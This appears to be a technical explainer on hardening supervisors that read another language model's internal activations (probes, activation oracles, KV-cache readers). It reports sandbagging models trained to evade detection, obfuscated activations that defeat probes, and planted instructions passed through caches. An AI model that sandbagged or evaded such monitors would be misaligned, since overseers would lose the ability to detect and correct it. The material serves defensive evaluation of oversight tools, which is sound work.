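# Hardening supervisors that read another model's internal activations

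## How a supervisor reads another model's activations, and how it can be misled

People who oversee a large language model mostly rely on its text, which includes the prompt, the answer and any written reasoning. A newer method is to examine the numbers the model computes as it runs. These numbers, called *activations*, can hold information that never appears in the text, such as a secret word that the model uses but has learned not to write. The model being inspected is the *subject model*, and any tool that takes its activations as input is a *reader*. Researchers have built readers ranging from classifiers that fit in one line of arithmetic to complete language models. A reader becomes a *supervisor* when its output triggers an action, such as blocking an answer or alerting a human.

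At that point the activations become worth tampering with. Someone who can shape them may be able to hide things from the supervisor, make it report something false or, if it is itself a language model, perhaps give it instructions. How serious each risk is depends largely on the kind of supervisor.

### What there is to read

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes every token through a stack of layers. For each token it carries along one long vector of numbers, called the *residual stream*, and every layer adds to it. Most readers take as input the value of this vector after a chosen layer, written *h* here. *Beyond tokens* (2026), a paper on communication between models, calls *h* a hidden state and uses "activation" for any intermediate output inside the network, while most work on readers calls *h* an activation.

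Layers also let the model draw on earlier tokens. Each layer computes two further vectors per token, a key and a value. The model compares each later token with the stored keys and mixes in the values whose keys match well. It keeps all these keys and values in the *KV cache* so that it need not compute them again. *Agent Primitives* (2026), which describes building blocks for systems of several cooperating models, relies on the fact that whatever the model writes next depends on the earlier text only through this cache. A second copy of the model that receives the cache can therefore continue more or less as though it had processed the text itself.

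### Three kinds of reader

The simplest reader is the *probe*, a small classifier that detects one property. Probing flourished between 2016 and 2019, when researchers asked whether they could extract things like sentence length or syntactic category from a layer's activations, as Barez, Wu and colleagues recount in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026). A linear probe takes in one activation and puts out one number:

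$$\text{score} = w \cdot h + b$$

Here *w* is a list of weights, one for each entry of *h*. The probe multiplies each entry by its weight, sums the products and adds the constant *b* to get a score. A sigmoid function can map the score to the range from 0 to 1, and a threshold converts it into a verdict. Training on labelled examples sets *w* and *b*.

*ARGUS* (2025), a defence against instructions that an attacker plants in a model's input, fits one such probe per layer on the last token's activation. The training labels mark whether the model answered the user or the attacker in each run. An earlier paper, *Are you still on track!?* (2024), trains a linear classifier on the difference between the activations before and after the model processes outside data. On a test set unlike the training data, the classifier almost perfectly distinguished runs that had drifted from the user's task from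 runs that had not.

The formula also shows that a probe cannot detect the part of *h* at right angles to *w*, because its score depends only on how far *h* points along *w*.

An *activation oracle* is a language model that answers questions about activations in ordinary language. The idea comes from LatentQA, a task and training method that Alexander Pan, Lijie Chen and Jacob Steinhardt introduced in 2024. Their method fine-tunes a language model on activations paired with questions and answers about them. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) broadened the training data and coined the name. Its oracle is a copy of the subject model plus an adapter, a small set of extra weights that fine-tuning adjusts while the original weights stay fixed. About a million training examples cover questions about the system prompt behind an activation (the standing instructions a model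 gets before a conversation), yes/no questions about the text the activation came from, and prediction of the words just before or after the activation's position in that text.

To use the oracle, an operator first runs the subject model on some text and records activations from one layer. The oracle gets a separate prompt, which names the layer, holds one placeholder token for each recorded activation and contains a question, say whether the text is positive in tone. The oracle begins to process this prompt. After its second layer, before it has written anything, the operator's code alters its residual stream at every placeholder. Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, write the alteration like this:

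$$r' = r + s \cdot |r| \cdot \frac{h}{|h|}$$

The vector *r* is the oracle's own activation at that placeholder before the insertion. Dividing the subject model's activation *h* by its length |*h*| gives a vector of length one in the same direction. Multiplying by |*r*| gives it the same length as *r*, so that activations from any layer are inserted at a size the oracle was trained on. The steering coefficient *s* sets the strength of the insertion and is 1 by default. The rest of the oracle's computation uses *r'*.

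The designers add to *r* instead of overwriting it because overwriting made the vectors at these positions grow by about five orders of magnitude during training. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) increased the strength of the insertion. This improved results marginally overall and more clearly on their measure of avoiding invented detail, which rose from 79% to 85%.

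The formula discards the length of *h*, so an attacker gains nothing against an oracle by making an activation larger. With a raw linear probe, by contrast, doubling *h* doubles *w·h*. The oracle receives only the direction of *h*, but in a space of thousands of dimensions a direction can carry a lot of information.

Some language-model readers depart from the question-and-answer format. *Telling FIBS* (2026), a paper on detecting sabotage and deception, used an oracle as a second reading alongside a probe and reduced the oracle's answer to a score, the probability of "No" divided by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No". The output is a single number, as with a probe, but a whole language model computes it from the activation. *PRISM* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2026) drops the question. Its reader takes activations from the last 128 tokens of the subject model's response,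 converts them into a prefix for its own input, and writes a bullet list of the instructions that the subject model is following.

The last kind of reader takes in a KV cache and continues from it. *When Latent Agents Lie* (Brito and Baquero, 2026) studied a system in which several specialist models each hold part of the evidence for a question. Each specialist sends a coordinator a short visible statement and its full cache, and the coordinator writes the final answer. The caches came to about 279 MB per question. If the sending and receiving models differ, another component has to translate the sender's cache into the receiver's format. The output is ordinary text with no restriction on topic or form. The foreign cache replaces context that the receiving model would otherwise have computed itself, whereas an oracle receives foreign material only in reserved slots, beside a question that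 the operator chose.

In these systems, the receiving model collaborates with the other model by answering questions or combining evidence. A monitor that reused a subject model's cache to avoid reprocessing a long transcript would likewise be reading a cache that another model produced. Evidence about cache readers therefore applies to supervisors by analogy, and it deserves less weight than a test on an actual supervisor.

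### Who can shape the activations

Brito and Baquero sort their attackers by what they can touch, and the sorting carries over to other readers.

A *text-only attacker* chooses text that the subject model processes, such as a prompt, a web page, or a document in a shared folder. The attacker can influence the supervisor only through the activations that the subject model computes from that text. Anyone who can send a message to a chatbot has this kind of access.

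An attacker with *write access* can replace, rescale or perturb the activations after the subject model produces them and before the reader receives them. Brito and Baquero consider an attacker who controls a specialist's runtime, a serving machine or the hosting infrastructure in between. If one company runs both the subject model and the reader on its own hardware, an attacker with that much access has already broken in, and the company may have worse problems than a misled probe. Write access is a more ordinary concern when caches move between machines or vendors.

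An attacker with *gradients* can also calculate how each small change to the reader's input moves its output, and use those calculations to search for an input that moves the output towards a chosen verdict. The result is an *optimised activation*. The attacker needs the reader's weights, or a good enough copy of them. Activation oracles are somewhat exposed to this attack because the oracle shares all its weights with the subject model except for the adapters, and Karvonen and colleagues have published their code and trained models. Brito and Baquero give their strongest attacker write access as well, but an attacker who can only supply text can still use gradients to choose that text.

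A supervisor can also be misled without any outsider, because training can change the subject model's activations. Fine-tuning for an unrelated purpose can accidentally move them away from those the supervisor was trained on. If training rewards the model for passing a probe, the model may also come to represent the same thing in a way the probe does not detect. Gressel and colleagues cite work on such learned evasion.

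Researchers have done more work with oracles on a milder case, in which the subject model has learned to keep a secret out of its text and no reader was involved in its training. The standard test bed is a version of the party game Taboo, in which a fine-tuned model gives hints about a word but never names it. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) made twenty such models from Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. Some cooperated by giving clues, and others refused to. An oracle trained only on the original model named the hidden word in 93% of cases when a cooperative model was giving a hint, which shows that the word was still in the activations even though the model kept it out of the text. The oracle did worse on the models that refused.

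### Missing what is present

Bersia and Gaintseva then trained oracles on the activations of the secret-keeping models themselves, and these oracles did worse than the original. On cooperative models fine-tuned only on the game, the original oracle named the word 94% of the time. Oracles trained on a model with a different secret named it 71% of the time, and oracles trained on a model with the same secret only 35%. Linear probes could still decode the word from inside the failing oracle, so the oracle had received the information but did not put it into words. This *blind spot* arose without an attacker. Possibly the oracle learns to disregard the word because it is present behind every training example but helps to answer none of the training questions.

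The drop is large, but the 94% starting point overstates the oracle's ability. Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracle on Taboo models from earlier work by Bartosz Cywiński and colleagues. The fine-tuning data for those models was 90% ordinary chat, to guard against the unusually readable traces that narrow fine-tuning can leave. The oracle was right 21% of the time on these models, though they also belonged to a different model family. The best earlier interpretability method was right 4% of the time.

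Some misses happen because the threshold for answering "Yes" is wrong, even though the oracle has picked up useful information from the activations. Bauer and colleagues found that oracles built on Qwen models often default to "No" whatever the question. On a test of whether a subject model was telling users what they wanted to hear, the original oracle scored 50%, the same as a coin toss. When they ranked cases by the gap between the oracle's "Yes" and "No" scores, the area under the ROC curve was 0.83, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A supervisor that used only the oracle's plain answers would have been useless on this test, even though the underlying scores contained a decent signal.

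Gressel and colleagues cite earlier work in which deliberately obfuscated activations evaded probing detectors. They give this as one reason to want a reader that reports in words, but their argument does not establish that such a reader is any harder to evade.

### Reporting what is absent

A probe raises a false alarm when *h* lies far enough along *w* for a reason unrelated to the property the probe is meant to detect. Probes trained on one kind of text are prone to this because they can learn superficial cues that correlated with the property in training. In informal experiments, people have used gradient descent to find vectors that make an oracle give a chosen answer, but such a vector does not always have the matching effect on the subject model. For cache readers, Brito and Baquero found that specialists making targeted false claims could steer some of the coordinator's answers.

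Opinions differ on how much an invented finding matters compared with a miss. Gressel and colleagues trained their instruction-listing reader with a reward that weighted recovered instructions at 1.0 and invented ones at −0.4. They reasoned that a missed covert instruction goes unnoticed, while an auditor can see an invented one and check it. That makes sense if a person reviews the list, but less sense if the supervisor acts on its own, because an invented finding then blocks a harmless answer before anyone has looked.

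### Inventing an answer with no attacker present

Wrong answers with no reliable sign of uncertainty are by far the best-documented failure of activation oracles. Karvonen and colleagues report that their oracle often guesses wrong and was never trained to express uncertainty. Torrielli and colleagues tested four oracles on the secret-word game, and they answered correctly on between 17% and 65% of samples. The oracles' numerical confidence ratings were not a useful signal for any of the four, and the largest Qwen oracle gave higher ratings on average when it was wrong.

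The wrong answers have more than one cause. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* tested the released Qwen3 oracles on questions that could not be answered from nearby text, and they performed at or near chance on all three tasks. The oracle was asked to predict the result of an arithmetic problem from activations taken before any digit of the result appeared, and it gave the same few numbers whatever the problem. Elsewhere it seemed to reconstruct and paraphrase the surrounding text, which can be mistaken for insight into the subject model. An oracle is also a capable language model, so it can ignore the activations and answer from general knowledge. On topics that Chinese models censor, the oracle's own pretraining knowledge dominated.

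Anthropic describes a subtler version of this problem in its summary of the original oracle work. A subject model may represent several facts about a user without inferring from them that the user is Irish. An oracle trained to predict where users come from might make that inference itself and attribute it to the subject model. A linear probe is much less likely to do this because it has very little capacity to combine information.

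Natural language autoencoders, in which one model describes an activation in words and a second rebuilds the activation from that description, have the same fault as oracles. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) try to reduce it in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*.

Asking the same question repeatedly helps identify reliable answers. On the secret-word task, Bauer and colleagues sampled ten answers per question and kept only the questions on which at least 80% of the samples agreed. Precision rose from 46.6% to 94.3%, but only 19.4% of the questions met the threshold. An auditor with time to spare can accept that loss, but a supervisor that has to rule on every conversation would have no usable answer in about four out of five cases.

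This makes attacks on oracles hard to measure. If an oracle is wrong in half its cases without an attack, a wrong answer under attack is weak evidence that the attack had any effect.

### Following an instruction carried in the activations

A probe cannot fail in this way because it outputs a single number for any *h*, and that number can only be wrong by being too high or too low.

A model that continues from another model's cache can be misled by planted instructions. In *Latent-in-the-Middle*, Baser, Jain and colleagues (2026) tested a model hardened against such instructions. It followed 0.4% of them when it processed the text itself, but up to 44.2% when it continued from a cache computed by another model.

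Whether activation oracles obey instructions carried in the activations they read is an open question. A literature search found no direct test, though one may exist. The closest work is by Gressel and colleagues, whose evaluation includes subject models under prompt injection. They test whether the reader lists the planted instruction, not whether it would carry it out.

The activations an oracle reads could influence which instruction it obeys. Torrielli and colleagues point out that inserting an activation into an oracle is the same addition that other researchers use to steer a model's behaviour, only for a different purpose. Steering can also change which instruction a model obeys. *Do Large Language Models Encode Instruction Overwrites?* reports that models represent carrying out an injected instruction differently from carrying out the original task, and that adding a single vector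 makes them stick to the original task more often. An oracle is a copy of such a model, and it normally works by adding another model's activations to its own residual stream.

An oracle's training, however, discourages it from obeying instructions it reads in activations. Many of its training examples come from subject models that were told to do something, such as talk like a pirate, and the correct response is to describe the instruction. The activations also usually come from much deeper in the subject model than the oracle's second layer, after which they are inserted, so a direction that steers the subject's behaviour may have little effect on the oracle's. Neither point settles whether an oracle would obey, and testing it does not seem to require many resources.

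Even apart from instructions, a language-model reader can fail in more ways than a probe. Its output can be vague, off topic, fluent but false, or correct about something nobody asked. Restricting the output prevents some of these failures. When Torrielli and colleagues had their oracles score a fixed list of twenty candidate words instead of writing freely, accuracy rose for every oracle and more than doubled for one. A reader limited to "Yes" or "No" can make only the two errors a probe can make. However, the activation still passes through dozens of layers of a general-purpose model before the reader answers, and an attacker can try to exploit any of them.

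The insertion can also do damage by itself. *When Does Latent Communication Pay?* (2026) describes a critic, a model that reviews and corrects another model's answers, that received a hidden signal as sixteen artificial vectors in front of its context. The critic's net correction (answers put right minus answers spoiled) was +1 with no insertion, −4 with the same information as visible text, and −36 with the hidden vectors. Shuffling the signals across cases gave −46, and so did random vectors, so the critic got worse without an attack or any meaningful content in the vectors. It also stopped keeping to the required answer format in roughly a fifth to a quarter of cases. Unlike an activation oracle, the critic had no training on such input, so the size of the damage probably does not carry over to oracles.

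## What counts as evidence that a reader has become harder to fool

The obvious way to test a defence against any of these failures is to collect some attacks, run the reader on them with and without the defence, and count how many it catches each time. This *fixed test set* measures how well the reader does against attackers who don't know about the defence. In an *adaptive test*, the attacker studies the defence, then searches for inputs that get past it. A defence can do very well on a fixed test set and fail an adaptive test almost completely.

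### Why fixed tests mislead

Researchers learned this on image classifiers. An *adversarial example* is an image changed too slightly for a person to notice, but enough to make the classifier mislabel it. Attackers usually find such images by following gradients. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Each defence's designers had argued that it withstood an attacker with full access to the classifier.

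Seven of the nine defences relied on *obfuscated gradients*, which means they made the gradient useless for finding images that fool the classifier, though such images still existed. Other search methods defeated six of the seven completely and one partially. One defence, PixelDefend, had a reported accuracy of 46% under attack, but only 9% in the retest. The other two defences both trained the classifier on adversarial examples, and the better of them still labelled 47% of the attacked images correctly.

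Athalye and his co-authors listed warning signs of obfuscated gradients, such as random guessing finding failures that a gradient search missed. Other researchers then began to treat the absence of these signs as proof of robustness. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) showed that their absence is not conclusive, notably for defences that add random noise.

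The 2018 paper also defined an adaptive attack as one built after the defence is completely specified, using full knowledge of the defence and limited only by the *threat model*, the stated assumptions about what an attacker can know and access. If the designers later change the defence, they need a new adaptive test. No number of failed attacks proves that a defence is robust, though one successful attack is enough to refute the claim.

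By 2020 nearly all new defences came with an adaptive test, up from about a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) took thirteen recent defences from leading conferences, almost all of which had reported such a test, and circumvented every one. Some designers had reused an attack built for another defence, and others had optimised a quantity that did not track whether the attack succeeded. No single attack worked on all thirteen, so Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody can automate this kind of testing. Reporting an adaptive test is therefore not enough on its own. It also matters how hard the testers tried to break the defence, and people testing their own defence have little reason to try hard.

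The same thing has since happened with language models. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked twelve defences against planted instructions and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its developer's rules). Most of the original papers had reported attack success near zero, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve. Against two defences that change the prompt, success rose from as little as 1% with a standard set of attacks to above 95% with adaptive ones.

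Nasr and colleagues found gradient search unreliable on text, because words can't be changed by tiny amounts, and human attackers often did better than programs. Activations are continuous, like pixels, so the record of attacks on image classifiers is probably a better guide to what an attacker who can edit activations directly could do. An attacker limited to text has a harder search, but surviving only automated text attacks is weak evidence that a defence is robust.

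*Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* (Bailey, Serrano and colleagues, 2026) reports that adaptive tests drove detection by probes close to zero while the harmful behaviour persisted, although some probe designs were harder to fool than others.

A small experiment shows the difference between testing a detector against fixed attacks and testing it against attacks adapted to it. In *Stress-Testing Sandbagging Detection Under Adaptive Attack*, Soopal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models to *sandbag*, which here means deliberately failing maths problems they could otherwise solve when the prompt contained a marker announcing an audit. A statistical check on the models' written answers distinguished answers to prompts with the marker from answers to prompts without it, with an area under the ROC curve (AUC) of 0.978. After two rounds of retraining the models to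 evade that check, the AUC was 0.560, barely better than chance, but the marker still cut accuracy from 42.5% to 2.5%. The study tested its probes only against fixed attacks, so their scores are no evidence of how they would perform against an attacker who targets activations.

Any such test should include that last accuracy figure, because it shows whether the attack is happening at all. Soopal and colleagues had eight other sandbagging models that lost between 40 and 84.5 points of accuracy under the prompt used to build them, but none of the eight sandbagged under the slightly different prompt used to score the detectors. Without checking accuracy under the second prompt, the researchers could have counted detectors that raised no alarm as failures, or credited a probe with detecting behaviour that was absent.

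### Detection at a tolerable number of false alarms

AUC is the chance that a reader gives a random harmful case a higher score than a random harmless one, with ties counting as half. It doesn't use a threshold, but a supervisor needs one, so the *detection rate at a fixed false positive rate* is more useful. To find it, the operator decides what share of harmless cases the supervisor may flag, sets the threshold accordingly, and measures what share of harmful cases the supervisor catches.

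Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 harmless requests and 100 harmful ones. A supervisor with a 1% false positive rate and 90% detection flags 10,000 harmless requests and 90 harmful ones. In general,

$$\text{share of alarms that are real} = \frac{d \cdot H}{d \cdot H + f \cdot N}$$

where *d* is the detection rate, *H* the number of harmful cases, *f* the false positive rate and *N* the number of harmless cases. Here the share is 90 in 10,090, or about 0.9%, so a reviewer would open roughly 112 flagged requests for each harmful one. Cutting *f* to 0.01% would leave 100 false alarms, but the higher threshold would usually miss more of the harmful requests as well.

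If attackers cut detection from 90% to zero in this example, the number of alarms would drop only from 10,090 to 10,000, and nobody watching the size of the review queue would notice.

A monitor can have a high AUC and still detect poorly at a threshold an operator could accept. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, tested activation monitors in four settings. A monitor for high-stakes requests that combined activations with text features had an AUC of 0.957. It caught 64% of the high-stakes requests with the threshold set for 5% false alarms, and 74% with it set for 10%. Part of the shortfall came from a cautious threshold, since the monitor flagged only 0.7% of harmless requests at the 5% setting. The activations did help, as text features alone caught 38%.

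In another setting, the monitor had to predict whether an agent (a model that acts through software tools) would carry out a planted instruction. One probe had an AUC of 0.92 over individual runs, yet at the 5% setting it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed. That sample is small, two short of Gao's own minimum, but bad luck is unlikely to explain missing every case. Two other monitors, with thresholds set for 10% false alarms, had false alarm rates of 18.7% and 20% on the test data.

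The unit of counting matters too. If a supervisor checks a harmless task ten times, with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

$$1 - (1 - 0.05)^{10} \approx 0.40$$

If a supervisor has a 5% false positive rate per check and its errors are independent, it will interrupt 64% of harmless tasks that involve twenty checks. Checks on the same task tend to agree, which lowers the figure, to as little as 5% if they agree completely. A false positive rate per token or per message therefore does not determine how often the supervisor interrupts a harmless task.

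Verifying a very low false positive rate also takes many harmless cases. Suppose the operator sets the threshold at the highest score among *m* independent harmless cases. The chance that the true false positive rate exceeds *f* is then at most (1 − *f*)^*m*. Keeping that chance below 5% takes 59 cases when *f* is 5%, as Gao calculates. By the same formula, it takes 299 cases when *f* is 1% and nearly 30,000 when *f* is 0.01%. One of Gao's settings had 23 cases, too few to set a threshold for even a 10% false positive rate. Detection rates reported at a 0.1% false positive rate from a few hundred harmless examples are mostly noise.

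All of these figures are for ordinary inputs. Gao ran no adaptive attacks, so the detection rates are a baseline that an attacker would lower.

### A probe that detects the fine-tuning

A probe can have a high detection rate and few false alarms while detecting the wrong thing. To build a probe for some hidden behaviour, researchers often fine-tune a model to have that behaviour and train the probe to tell its activations from the original model's. But only one of the two models has been fine-tuned, so the probe may learn to detect fine-tuning instead of the behaviour.

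Soopal and colleagues' probe perfectly separated a sandbagging model from the original. When they ran it on two harmless adapters, fine-tuned in the same way but without any sandbagging, it flagged 99.0% of the examples from one and 99.5% from the other. On a service where customers fine-tune their own models, a supervisor built on this probe would flag nearly every customer.

The control is a harmless adapter that matches the suspect one as closely as possible. One such control was trained on the attack's own training prompts, with every answer correct. A new probe trained to separate the sandbagging model from this control reached an AUC of 1.000 with at most 1.5% false positives. But on three pairs from fresh training runs, its AUCs were 0.158, 0.128 and 0.489, which means that on two of the pairs it mostly ranked the harmless examples above the sandbagging ones.

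Pooling several training runs did not help enough. The researchers had decided in advance that a probe must reach an AUC of 0.9 with at most 10% false positives on at least four of five held-out runs. The pooled probe met both thresholds on one run, and a probe trained against three kinds of harmless adapter met them on two. The tests mostly used 3-billion-parameter models sandbagging on a single kind of maths problem, so the exact rates may not carry over to larger systems. Each adapter took under four minutes to train, so there is little reason to omit the harmless-adapter control.

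Another way to find out what a probe responds to is to remove the thing it supposedly depends on. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) applies this to detectors that judge whether a response breaks a stated rule. Deleting the rule, or swapping it for a different one, did not significantly worsen detection in any of twenty domains. A control that depended on the rule alone collapsed in nineteen of them, so the test could have shown an effect. The detectors had presumably learned what rule-breaking responses tend to look like, which can work well until the rule changes.

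### An oracle that recovers the text

An activation oracle can reconstruct the text around an activation and answer from that, which researchers call *text inversion*. Its training encourages this because it consists mostly of predicting nearby words. A correct answer doesn't show whether the oracle did this. The operator already has the text, so an oracle that only recovers it adds little to a text monitor, and whatever misleads the monitor would probably mislead the oracle too.

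*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo et al., 2025) tested a model that received only the subject model's input text on questions that earlier work had used to evaluate such readers. On Llama 3, this text-only model and a reader trained with the LatentQA method both averaged 64% correct. On Ministral, another open model, the text-only model scored 68% and the reader 61%.

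A direct test of the mechanism used one model to reconstruct the input text from the activations and an ordinary model to answer questions from the reconstruction. This did at least as well as the activation reader on four of six types of question. The questions concerned facts such as a country's currency, so these benchmarks could not show whether readers ever recover anything deeper from the activations.

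The basic control is thus a text-only baseline, which gets the same questions and text but no activations. Karvonen and colleagues saw why this matters when they informally tested an oracle on a film description containing three factual errors. The oracle flagged three statements and was right about two. Asking the subject model follow-up questions worked about as well, and they did not pursue the idea. A second check runs the oracle with no activations inserted, which exposes answers that come from its own general knowledge. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* proposes making this second check a standard part of evaluation.

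A stricter control keeps the text identical while the internal state varies. Bersia and Gaintseva asked their secret-keeping models for a hint but forced every model to give the same neutral reply, so anything the oracle got right about the secret had to come from the activations. An informal trial with released oracles used 54 text fragments that appeared both in complete problems and in problems missing a fact. The oracle classified both versions the same way in 53 cases.

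Bauer and colleagues include a same-text test in their evaluation suite, and their improved training raised the score on it considerably. In a single early run, they also trained a model on the same objective with the preceding text instead of activations, and it performed about as well as the oracle. They do not consider this strong evidence. If the result held up, they note, oracles would be no more useful than text readers for monitoring, though they might still help researchers find where a model stores something.

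Oracles pass some tests that they could not pass from the text alone. The released oracles could detect a slight artificial change to the subject model's activations before it showed in the model's writing. But when researchers edited a model's earlier reasoning and asked the oracle why the model was about to change course, its correct answers mostly restated keywords from the text just before the activations it was reading.

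Vague answers are also a problem because they can't be checked. Torrielli and colleagues cite a finding that about half of the released oracles' free-text answers were too generic. Better training reduces both vagueness and invented detail. Bauer and colleagues raised a score for specific answers from 0.076 to 0.205, where zero is chance, and found that inserting activations from more positions reduced invented detail, but their oracle still hallucinates often.

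A defence could reduce the number of false statements an attacker can extract from an oracle by making its answers vaguer. Counting only false statements would make this look like progress, so vague answers should count as misses when the supervisor needed a specific one.

### Questions to ask of every defence

- Which reader did the researchers test? A result on a linear probe may not hold for an oracle, and neither tells an operator much about a model that continues from another model's cache.
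- Which attacker did they assume? Text-only access, write access and gradients make for very different searches. Limits on computing power need a justification too, since an attack that takes ten seconds where it used to take one is still an attack.
- Was the test adaptive? If so, did the attack target the complete defence, and did anyone check that the harmful behaviour survived?
- What was the detection rate, at what false positive rate, and per what unit? For oracles this includes how often they give no usable answer.
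- What does the defence cost? Gao found that recording activations added no measurable delay to a single request, but that leaves out running the reader and reviewing its alarms. In the example above, a defence that raised the false positive rate from 1% to 2% would add 10,000 harmless requests to the review queue.

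## Restricting the supervisor to a narrow part of the activations

Most supervisors need only a little of the information in an activation. A supervisor that decides whether a user wants help with a weapon doesn't need the model's computations about French grammar, yet an attacker can exploit any part of *h* that affects the verdict. One defence is therefore to give the reader less information. The operator can choose *k* directions in the *d*-dimensional space of activations and give the reader only the *projection* of *h* onto them, written *Ph*. Alternatively, the operator can convert *h* into a short list of named concepts and give the reader only that list.

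### What projection removes

Let *u*₁ to *u*ₖ be vectors of length one, all at right angles to each other. Then

$$Ph = \sum_{i=1}^{k} (u_i \cdot h)\, u_i$$

The reader in effect receives *k* numbers per token, and anything in *h* at right angles to every one of the chosen directions disappears.

Now suppose something adds a disturbance *δ* to *h*, so that the reader receives *Ph* + *Pδ*. If *δ* points in a random direction, its squared length spreads evenly, on average, over all *d* dimensions, and the reader gets only the share that falls in *k* of them:

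$$\mathbb{E}\,|P\delta|^2 = \frac{k}{d}\,|\delta|^2$$

With *d* = 4096, the width of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and *k* = 8, on average 8/4096, or about 0.2%, of a random disturbance's squared length gets through, which is about 4.4% of its length. An attacker who knows the eight directions can put the whole disturbance inside them, so all of it gets through. A random disturbance would have to be about 23 times as long to move the reader's input as far. Testing with random noise will therefore make this defence look excellent but give almost no information about how well it resists attacks.

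Even against noise, projection helps only if the chosen directions hold more of the signal than random directions would. Eight random directions would keep 4.4% of the length of both *h* and the noise, so a disturbance as long as *h* would still be as large as the signal. If the eight chosen directions hold 44% of the length of *h*, the same disturbance shrinks to a tenth of the remaining signal. This ratio matters for activation oracles because the usual insertion step rescales its input to a standard length, which enlarges signal and noise together.

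### Why a linear probe gains nothing

If a linear probe's weight vector *w* already lies in the subspace, projecting *w* leaves it unchanged, and

$$w \cdot Ph = Pw \cdot h = w \cdot h$$

A linear probe already uses only one dimension of the activations, the direction *w*, so restricting it to a subspace that contains *w* doesn't change its score on any activation, tampered with or not. The smallest disturbance that shifts the score by a given amount still points along *w*, so the attack is exactly as hard as before.

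Projecting before training the probe is different, because training may then produce another *w*. Bhagoji, Cullina and colleagues (2017), in *Enhancing Robustness of Machine Learning Systems via Data Transformations*, explained why this could help a linear classifier. They projected the data onto its *principal components*, the directions along which it varies most. Suppose the data normally varies by about 1 along one direction and by about 0.01 along another. For the second direction to influence the score as much as the first, its weight has to be 100 times as large. An attacker can then shift the score as much with a push of 0.01 along the second direction as with a push of 1 along the first. Discarding the directions with little variation before training loses a little information, but it stops the attacker from using them to change the score with such small pushes.

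Bhagoji and colleagues reported that, on handwritten digits and motion data from phones, a fully informed attacker needed about twice the resources, while accuracy on ordinary inputs mostly dropped by 0.5% to 2%. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) retested the defence on 26 versions of the digit classifier, each with a different number of components. The version that was hardest to fool kept 25 components, and attackers had to change images nearly three times as much as for the same kind of network with all 784. But that kind of network was weak, and a standard convolutional network without any defence was more accurate and harder to fool. Adding the projection to a convolutional network gave no benefit.

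The same paper retested a detector that is closer to an activation supervisor. The detector ran principal component analysis on the inner layers of an image classifier and put a linear classifier on each layer. Its designers had reported that the first linear classifier caught 80% of attacked images with no false alarms. Against a stronger attack that was not designed to evade the detector, the first linear classifier caught 62% of attacked digits with 37% false alarms, and the full set flagged 92% of harmless digits.

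The convolutional comparison is the one to copy when testing a supervisor, because a restricted supervisor may perform better than its own unrestricted version but worse than another supervisor the operator could have used.

### Where a language-model reader could gain

Mathematically, the restriction helps an activation oracle more. Two activations that agree on the eight chosen numbers give the oracle the same input, and so produce the same distribution of answers. Nothing an attacker writes into the other 4,088 dimensions, including an instruction, reaches the oracle.

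By a rough count, the channel is 512 times smaller with eight numbers than with the full activation. If the oracle can distinguish 16 levels of each number, or 4 bits, eight numbers carry 32 bits per token and the full activation carries 16,384. The 16 levels are a guess, but the ratio does not depend on them.

But the limit applies to each token, and a supervisor may read many. A reader that takes 128 tokens, as PRISM does, would still receive 4,096 bits in this example, enough for an instruction of up to 512 characters of plain text. An oracle probably could not make sense of an instruction spelled out in eight unrelated properties, but an operator who wants a narrow channel should also limit the number of tokens.

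Narrowing has two further advantages in theory. An oracle that gets only eight numbers about chosen properties probably can't reconstruct the surrounding text from them, so it can't use text inversion to find the right answer. The oracle also becomes easier to test. With three directions, ten levels of each and a single token, there are only 1,000 possible inputs, and the operator can try them all. With eight directions there are 100 million, and with the full activation there are far too many to cover.

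The oracle would need training on projected activations, since they differ from the activations an ordinary oracle is trained on. The operator would also have to decide how to scale them. Rescaling *Ph* to a standard length amplifies even a faint trace in the subspace to full strength, while leaving its length alone lets an attacker influence the oracle more by making *Ph* larger.

### Choosing what to keep

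The most direct choice of subspace is the span of the weight vectors of probes for properties the operator cares about. *Achieving Data Efficient Neural Networks with Hybrid Concept-based Models* (2024) describes a counterpart for image classifiers, the *post-hoc concept bottleneck*, which first learns a direction for each concept and then projects the network's internal vector onto the space those directions span. The operator knows what each direction is supposed to mean, but any mistake in the probes carries over to the subspace. If a "sandbagging" probe has actually learned to detect fine-tuning, the oracle will receive a fine-tuning signal labeled as sandbagging.

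Principal components need no labels, and they keep as much of the ordinary variation in activations as any *k* directions can. But much of that variation has nothing to do with safety, so they leave the attacker more room for unrelated content than probe directions do. A rare dangerous property also contributes little to the overall variation, so it may fall outside the subspace.

*Sparse autoencoders* provide a list of concepts instead of a fixed subspace. A sparse autoencoder scores an activation against thousands of learned directions, called features, then sets most of the scores to zero and rebuilds the activation from the rest. Researchers make the list readable by naming each feature after the text that activates it. Barez and colleagues list known faults in these features, including some that never activate, duplicates, and sets of features that differ from one training run to the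 next.

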